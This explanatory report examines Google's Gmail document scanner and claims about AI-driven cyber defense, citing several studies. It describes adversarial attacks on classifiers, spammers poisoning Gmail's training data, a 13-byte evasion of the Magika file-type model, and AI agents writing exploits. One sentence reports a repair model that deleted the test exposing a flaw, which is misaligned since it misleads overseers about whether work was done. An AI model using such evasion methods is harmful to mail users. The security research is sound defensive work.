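Bursztein had made the general case for defenses like the document scanner nearly two years before he presented the scanner. In April 2018 he gave a talk at the RSA Conference on using AI against fraud and abuse, which he then turned into four blog posts. In the first, *Why AI is the key to robust anti-abuse defenses* (Bursztein, 2018), he argued that conventional defenses were falling behind because people had come to see a single spam email or abusive comment as a failure of the service, the amount and variety of material they posted had grown rapidly, and attackers had learned to coordinate and target a defense's weakest point.

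Bursztein opened with an example from outside malware detection, comment moderation at The New York Times. By his account, the newspaper announced in September 2017 that it would close its comment sections because it couldn't keep up with trolls. It later reopened them, and allowed comments on many more articles, with the help of Perspective API, a deep-learning system from Google and its technology incubator Jigsaw. Perspective scores about 11,000 comments a day for toxicity, and moderators concentrate on the ones likely to be toxic. People still review those comments, so in this case AI mainly helped a small team handle more of them.

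Bursztein gave three reasons why AI is better at defense than any other kind of system. First, it generalizes, so a classifier trained on examples of spam can recognize other spam even though nobody can define spam exactly. Second, it extrapolates from attacks it has already seen to identify new ones. Third, it combines all the available signals into the best possible decision, including signals that are informative only in combination. He thought deep learning strengthened the case because deep networks keep improving with more data and computing power, which would mean that a service that receives many attacks also has more to learn from.

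The only result Bursztein gave in numbers came from Gmail's spam filter, where a deep-learning classifier provided 3.5% additional coverage, mostly advanced spam and phishing that the rest of the filter missed. The rest included an older linear classifier, which gives each signal a fixed number of points and adds them up. He didn't say what the 3.5% was a percentage of, but it hardly matters, because 3.5% of everything caught is a 3.6% gain over the other detectors. If Gmail blocked 1,000 messages for a user, about 35 of them would have reached the inbox without the new classifier, which is a lot for users who regard even one as a failure.

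### The three claims against the scanner's record

Google built the document scanner to protect Gmail, not to test Bursztein's case for AI-driven defense, and the scanner's published results support some parts of that case much better than others.

Generalization has the most support. The scanner alone caught 36.1% of the malicious Office documents that Gmail detected in 2021, so it could recognize files that Gmail's other scanners missed or caught only later. But that figure covers the whole scanner, and the model is only one part of it. The document analyzer first strips away much of the obfuscation, and hand-written rules applied to the simplified code might have caught many of the same files. Google could have measured what the deep network added by giving the analyzer's output to both it and a linear classifier, then comparing how many malicious files each caught. The 2018 spam figure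 comes closer to such a comparison because a linear classifier was among the competing detectors, though Bursztein didn't say whether the two models received the same information.

He also wrote that classifiers block such content "accurately". The scanner's record can't support that claim without its false-positive rate. The model that treated ".dll" as a sign of malice also generalized from its examples, but incorrectly.

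Some evidence suggests that the model extrapolates. Most of the malicious documents Gmail blocked changed from one day to the next, and Bursztein's charts for December 2021 include an attack that the scanner blocked before other scanners did. Two less impressive explanations could also account for these results. The analyzer may have reduced a new file to the same code as an old one, so the model had nothing new to recognize. Or Google may have retrained the model on the attack's first samples before the other scanners received a signature.

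Researchers can separate these explanations by training a model on documents up to a set date, leaving it unchanged, and measuring how many it catches in each later week. They would also need to count how many of the later documents still looked new after simplification. If the model kept detecting those for months, it would be extrapolating well, but if detection collapsed within days, frequent retraining would explain most of the scanner's success. Google has not published such a test for the scanner.

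Bursztein (2018) distinguished mutated inputs, which are variations on a known attack, from zero-day inputs, which nobody has seen before, in *Attacks against machine learning*, the last of his four posts. Nearly everything in the scanner's record concerns mutated inputs, and Emotet's Excel 4.0 macros required an engineering fix before the scanner could handle them.

One example of combining signals is comparing an invoice's language with the sender's country. An invoice in Portuguese is normal from a Brazilian company and odd from a Norwegian one, while the reverse is true of an invoice in Norwegian. A linear classifier that scores language and country separately can't represent this, because it gives Portuguese the same score whoever the sender is. A deep network can learn to score the mismatch itself.

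The document scanner's network may well use relations of this kind, but no published figure isolates their effect. It is also not known whether the decision engine uses machine learning. The gains Google reported came from adding another detector, which could have helped even if the engine used a fairly crude rule to combine the detectors' results.

### The caveats of 2018

Google's researchers discussed the weaknesses of such models at the same conference. *Leveraging AI to protect our users and the web* (Bursztein and Goodfellow, 2018) describes two talks, one on using AI against abuse and one on attacks against the models. Ian Goodfellow led Google's research at the time on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people deceive models and how to prevent it.

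Bursztein warned that attackers "actively optimize" their attacks to lower a classifier's detection rate. Some underground services tested a customer's malware against all the antivirus programs, and others automatically disguised documents and sold them with a warranty that scanners would not detect them. A scanner's detection rate on last month's documents therefore measures its performance against attackers who may not have adapted to it yet. Bursztein advised defenders to slow that adaptation by limiting how often people can test files against a detector, and by giving as little feedback as possible, as late as possible.

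Researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could completely fool a neural network that classified images. An input that someone has altered on purpose to make a classifier mislabel it is called an adversarial input. Bursztein wrote that there was not yet an effective way to defend deep networks against these attacks.

Spammers also attacked the training data. Between late November 2017 and early 2018, they made at least four large-scale attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of their own messages as "not spam". The document scanner was probably less exposed to this tactic because the labeling methods Bursztein described in 2020 (rescans, sandbox tests and clustering) do not depend directly on users' reports.

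His main remedy was to combine different kinds of detectors. For spam, Gmail used a reputation system, the linear classifier, the deep-learning classifier and "a few other secret techniques". He also told defenders to plan and rehearse for the unpredictable attack that would eventually disrupt a classifier.

According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, techniques that make a model more robust to deception often make it less accurate, because they prevent it from using certain patterns that help it predict. Suppose that filler text in a macro is good evidence of an attack, but attackers can leave it out at will. A model that relies on filler will miss the attackers who drop it. Training the model to ignore filler makes it harder to fool in this way, but it also loses evidence against attackers who still use filler.

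CSET's example is an antivirus system that keeps adapting to new malware. Hardening such a system makes it worse at detecting new malware, an ability that Bursztein's argument about extrapolation depends on. How much hardening reduces this ability in Gmail's scanner is unknown, since Google didn't publish the scanner's accuracy on either ordinary files or files designed to fool it.

CSET agrees with Bursztein about using several systems, and wants some of them to work without machine learning. But it warns that reliance on machine learning creates new points of attack, because many defenses come to depend on the same tools, services and data.

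### Magika and the 13 bytes

Gmail depended in this way on Magika, the model that identifies each attachment's file type and helps route it to the right specialized scanner. Google had released Magika as open source, and the public copy was identical to the model in Gmail. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which Bursztein co-wrote, examines what an attacker could do with that copy.

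They found that changing 13 bytes of a file, enough to hold 13 ordinary letters, fooled Magika in 90% of cases without breaking the file or changing what it did. The result held for all seven common formats they tested, including PDF, Word and Excel. Office files needed the most changes. When there was no limit on the number of bytes changed, the attack always worked.

The 90% success rate applies to Magika, and Gmail as a whole is harder to attack. With Google's permission, the researchers did get one altered malicious PDF through Gmail to their own account. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus programs already missed, and because of the test conditions, some recipients' computers might not have opened it. This single delivery proves that the attack was possible, but it can't be used to estimate how often the attack would succeed.

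Google then deployed a hardened version of the model. A well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded against it only 20% of the time. The two results are not directly comparable, because the attacker had an exact copy of the model in the first test but not in the second. Some of the improvement therefore comes from secrecy, but secrecy alone was not enough. When the researchers only retrained Magika and withheld the new version, a simple attack succeeded much less often, but a more determined attacker could regain most of the lost success rate.

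Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika take enough effort to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. They did not claim to have solved the general problem, which remained unsolved after more than a decade of research. Bursztein's caveat about neural networks therefore still held seven years after he wrote it.

The study tested the router, not the document scanner, so it does not measure how easily an attacker could fool the scanner. Its results complicate the advice to combine detectors. When detectors examine the same file in parallel, one can catch what another misses, but a scanner that depends on a router cannot catch a file it never receives. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of the malicious documents that reach it. If the router delivers 97 out of 100, the scanner catches about 87. If attackers fool the router nine times in ten, only ten arrive and the scanner,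 at the same 90% rate, catches nine.

Adding more scanners behind the same router would hardly help, because they would all miss the same files. Gmail was less exposed than this example suggests, because it also had other ways of identifying file types. Magika had also increased the number of files sent to the document scanners.

### From better filters to the balance of power

Bursztein compared AI with other defensive tools in 2018, but by 2024 he was comparing defenders with attackers. In *How Large Models Are Reshaping the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2024), he told the RSA Conference that AI "will give the advantage back to the defenders". He repeated the prediction at the Global AI Symposium in *AI for Cybersecurity* (2024), whose closing slide reads "AI will ultimately tip the balance in favor of the defenders".

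This claim is much harder to establish, because defenders can gain from AI and still lose ground if attackers gain more. The scanner's figures describe only the defenders' side. Bursztein acknowledged that AI lowers the bar for attackers, but said it also greatly increases what defenders can handle. SC Media's *RSAC 2024* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI would "eventually" return the advantage to defenders, and that he didn't expect this within months.

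In the results he showed at RSA, a specialized model for malicious documents was 99% accurate on a set of files from VirusTotal, while Google's general-purpose model Gemini Pro reached 91% with a tuned prompt and no further training. The specialized model was also about 100 times faster, and Bursztein said that running large language models at Gmail's scale was infeasible. He didn't say whether the specialized model was a version of the 2019 scanner, but the comparison supports Google's earlier choice of a purpose-built classifier for Gmail.

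Other defensive uses were at an earlier stage. Language models helped Google's staff write summaries of security incidents 51% faster, but people still had to check the summaries. A model used to repair software fixed 15% of a set of simple flaws. In some of its failed repairs, it disabled the faulty code or deleted the test that had exposed the flaw.

Defenders' data is a better reason to expect them to have an advantage. Anton Chuvakin, a security adviser at Google Cloud, argued in IT Brew's *RSA 2024* (2024) that defenders know more about their own systems and that whoever has more data wins in the long term. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, also expected AI to help defense more than offense in the near term, but he told the conference he had "no idea" about the long term.

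The scanner fits well with the argument that defenders have more data than attackers. Gmail receives documents from a vast number of attackers, while each attacker sees mostly its own. But hardly any other defender has Gmail's traffic, so a small company running its own mail server can get this advantage only through products that pool data from many customers.

In April 2025 Google announced Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental AI model for security professionals. Bursztein and Tishchenko (2025), in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*, wrote that defenders have to guard against every threat, while an attacker needs to find only one flaw. They argued that AI could help shift the balance back toward defenders by multiplying the work each professional can do. Sec-Gemini beat other models by at least 11% on a multiple-choice test about cyber threats and by at least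 10.5% on a test of identifying the root causes of software flaws. These tests measure knowledge and analysis, not how many attacks the model prevents.

The asymmetry also applies to email. If a scanner stops 99 of every 100 malicious documents, an attacker who sends 1,000 still gets ten through. Better detection makes attacks harder, but the attacker still has the advantage of needing to succeed only once.

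### AI agents are a different case

The scanner's success is evidence that learned classifiers can strengthen a mail filter, but it provides very little evidence about whether defenders' AI agents will find and repair flaws faster than attackers' agents can exploit them. The scanner only estimates whether a document is malicious, and Google can later check the answer. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing tools and changing its plan.

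Bursztein's 2024 RSA slides cited research on the "current inability" of models to generate exploits. In May 2026, *ExploitGym*, by Wang, Schiller and colleagues, reported that AI agents could write working ones. Bursztein is a co-author, but the academic authors designed the benchmark and its methods, while those from industry gave advice, provided access to models and helped run some experiments.

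The researchers gave agents 898 real flaws in ordinary programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. For each flaw, an agent had two hours to develop an attack that ran code without permission. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 120, with standard software protections and the companies' safety filters switched off.

When the researchers repeated the successful attacks with the software protections on, Mythos Preview's total fell to 45 and GPT-5.5's to 21. In a separate test with OpenAI's default safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit. The software protections, such as storing a program's data at unpredictable places in memory, come from decades of conventional security engineering, so AI did not provide the defense that stopped most of these attacks. Wang and colleagues call the skill dual-use because defenders can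 also use it, for instance to identify which flaws most urgently need fixing.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, reports that in November 2026 Google described what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. Google said the system analyzed newly published software fixes and worked out how to attack computers that lacked them. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, reports that Google did not disclose the number of victims and that some AI-written exploits failed. Defenders can counter this kind of attack by installing fixes sooner, but a scanner for email attachments does not help them do that.
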